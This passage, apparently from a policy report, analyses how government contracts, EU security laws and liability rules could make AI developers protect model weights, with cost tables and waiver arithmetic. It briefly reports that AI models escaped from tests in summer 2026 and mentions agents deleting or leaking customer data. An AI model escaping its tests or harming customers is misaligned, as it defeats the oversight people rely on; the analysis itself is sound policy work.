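| $500 million | $150 million | 70% |
| $1 billion | $300 million | 40% |
| $1.67 billion | $500 million | 0% |

The table also shows why agencies should agree on the same security condition. Five agencies with contracts of $200 million each would together offer a profit of $300 million, and the developer would have to build the defences only once. If every agency wrote its own rules, the developer might have to pay for several overlapping sets of defences.

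Government contracts are small compared with the largest developers' sales. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. A $200 million contract is 0.4% of that, but would be 40% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales. Contract conditions therefore influence smaller developers most, and their models are usually less dangerous.

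A contract can be worth more than its profit, however. Freshfields reports that companies that invested early in meeting defence security rules gained a competitive edge. Better security also protects the developer's own property. In the earlier hypothetical, the government had to contribute $260 million before a developer would buy a protection programme. If the developer also won a contract with $60 million in profit by buying the programme, a $200 million contribution would be enough.

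A developer that loses the government as a customer can also lose private business. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026, largely over limits the company placed on military uses of its models, and a federal appeals court later backed the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its supply chain. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advises contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. If many did, Anthropic would lose far more business than its own Pentagon contract.

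Developers seem to care about these sales. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that after models escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, technology companies offered ideas to keep federal contracts coming, while the White House worked with them on undisclosed safety measures. A contract could therefore persuade a developer to accept a condition costing tens of millions, but it probably won't pay for SL5 without a large public contribution.

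Access to a whole market is worth much more. If a developer earned $10 billion a year from European customers at the same 30% margin, its profit would be $3 billion, six times the $500 million cost of meeting the condition, so it would comply, though reluctantly.

### What the European Union requires of sellers

Three European laws set security duties for companies that sell in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters.

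| Law | Who has to comply | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of software and connected devices | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers that place such models on the EU market | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
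| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software and AI | Products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act makes much of the secure-by-design approach a legal requirement. Manufacturers must assess the risks while designing a product, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and give it secure default settings. They must also supply security updates, normally for at least five years, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

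A coding agent that customers install on their computers would normally count as a product under this law. A model that customers use only through a website mostly would not, and neither would software that volunteers give away non-commercially. Makers can certify most products themselves. The law protects users from insecure products, so it does little to prevent the theft of a developer's model weights.

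The AI Act addresses theft more directly by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that frontier models exceed. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

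"Adequate" is vague, so the European Commission approved a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to SL3. The developer must also report a theft of model weights within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt.

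The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible, because stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation. A developer that cared only about the fine would spend $500 million on security only if this cut its chance of the maximum fine by at least 33 percentage points. Regulators have had these powers for four months, so it is too early to know how often they will use them.

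The AI Act applies only to models that developers place on the market, so a research model that a company keeps for itself, like the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, may fall outside it. The Act has separate cybersecurity rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

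The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, but it sets no security standard in advance. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and the maker remains liable even if a hacker contributed to the harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

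Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. A hospital that had to cancel operations after an attack couldn't recover its costs. An injured patient could claim, but would have trouble showing that a model stolen from a developer's servers was a defective product that the developer had put on sale. The Commission proposed another directive to help people harmed by AI sue under ordinary negligence rules, but withdrew it in 2025.

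### Fixed duties or liability

Under a fixed duty, a company must have specified protection in place before anything goes wrong. Under liability, it chooses its own protection but must pay for any harm afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, while fixed duties are better when victims are unlikely to sue successfully or the harm could exceed what the company can pay.

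The earlier worked example shows how these problems compare. In it, a breach costs the developer $1 billion and society as a whole $10 billion, and society does best if the developer spends $90 million on security.

| Rule | Spending | Chance of a breach | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 22 | 3.2% | 338 |
| Liability, but victims succeed only 10% of the time | 34 | 2.3% | 263 |
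| Liability, and victims succeed a third of the time | 53 | 1.6% | 211 |
| Full liability, but the developer is worth only 3,000 | 45 | 1.8% | 227 |
| A duty to spend 90 | 90 | 1.0% | 190 |
| A duty to spend 180 | 180 | 0.5% | 233 |

A duty to spend exactly the right amount on security does best. But a regulator that demanded twice that amount would do worse than a liability rule under which victims won only a third of their cases. A mistake of that size is plausible, since nobody knows how much security a dollar buys at a frontier developer. The duty's result in the table also depends on the developer spending the money well, which a regulator would have to check.

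Courts could make up for victims' low success rate by awarding larger damages. If victims win a third of the time, tripling their damages restores the developer's full incentive to prevent harm, as long as the developer can pay. A company as valuable as Anthropic could pay for most accidents, but a start-up couldn't, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

Liability is much weaker against theft by a state, because an intelligence service tries to leave no evidence and its victims may never learn which model it used. In the earlier example of all-or-nothing protection against a state, a developer would buy the programme only if it expected to bear at least $7.5 billion of the loss from a theft. If victims won their claims a third of the time, it would expect to bear $4 billion and would buy nothing. On those figures, a duty to install the programme would leave society $100 million better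 off.

Liability is better suited to harms such as a released agent deleting a customer's files or leaking private messages. The customer knows which company made the agent, the loss is usually small enough for that company to pay, and the company knows far more than a regulator about how to prevent it. A government can use both, with fixed duties for guarding weights and liability for ordinary product failures.

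### Lost bidders, small firms and waivers

Strict conditions may drive away the bidders a government most wants. If four developers could do a job and only one met the condition, that developer could also raise its price. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up government business over terms it dislikes, although the disputed terms concerned military use of its models rather than security. The Pentagon later announced agreements with eight other companies in May 2026, including OpenAI and Google. A government can do without one supplier if it has several good ones, but it has much less freedom when only one company sells the capability it needs.

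Officials can also use the same contracts for aims unrelated to security. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes October guidance meant to support the Trump administration's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. Each extra condition gives a developer another reason to decline the contract. A condition tied to a published technical standard is easier to keep separate from politics than one that officials can interpret as they like.

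The objection about small firms and universities is stronger, because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose that meeting a condition costs $1 million. That is 0.5% of a $200 million contract, but all the profit on a $3.3 million contract with a 30% margin. An August 2026 commentary published by CEPA points out that smaller companies and public bodies already lack the money for adequate cybersecurity, and recommends combining procurement rules with regulation, insurance requirements and tax incentives.

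Agencies can avoid much of this burden by basing security conditions on what each recipient holds. Section 1513 already calls for rules narrowly tailored to a supplier's technology and tasks. A start-up with weights as dangerous as OpenAI's needs a shielded room, however few people it employs, but a small firm that builds a scheduling tool on somebody else's model doesn't. A government could also fund a secure facility for small developers and university researchers to use.

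Waivers are probably the most serious problem with security conditions. A government will be most tempted to waive a condition for the most capable models, which are also the ones most worth stealing. Congress has banned the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign developers, but allows case-by-case waivers for research and some national security work. These exceptions can be reasonable, since an agency may need to study a rival's model, but developers will consider the likelihood of a waiver when deciding whether to meet a condition.

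Suppose a condition costs $50 million to meet and the contract brings $60 million in profit before that cost. A developer that complies keeps $10 million. One that ignores the condition keeps $60 million if it gets a waiver and nothing if it doesn't. On average, ignoring the condition is more profitable whenever the chance of a waiver is above one in six, so even occasional waivers can remove the incentive to meet an expensive condition.

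A government can discourage waivers by limiting how long they last, charging the developer for them (for example, through a lower contract price), and requiring officials to justify them. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must now notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons and give the reason and expected duration. Congress could require the same notice when the Pentagon buys from an AI developer that hasn't met the security conditions.
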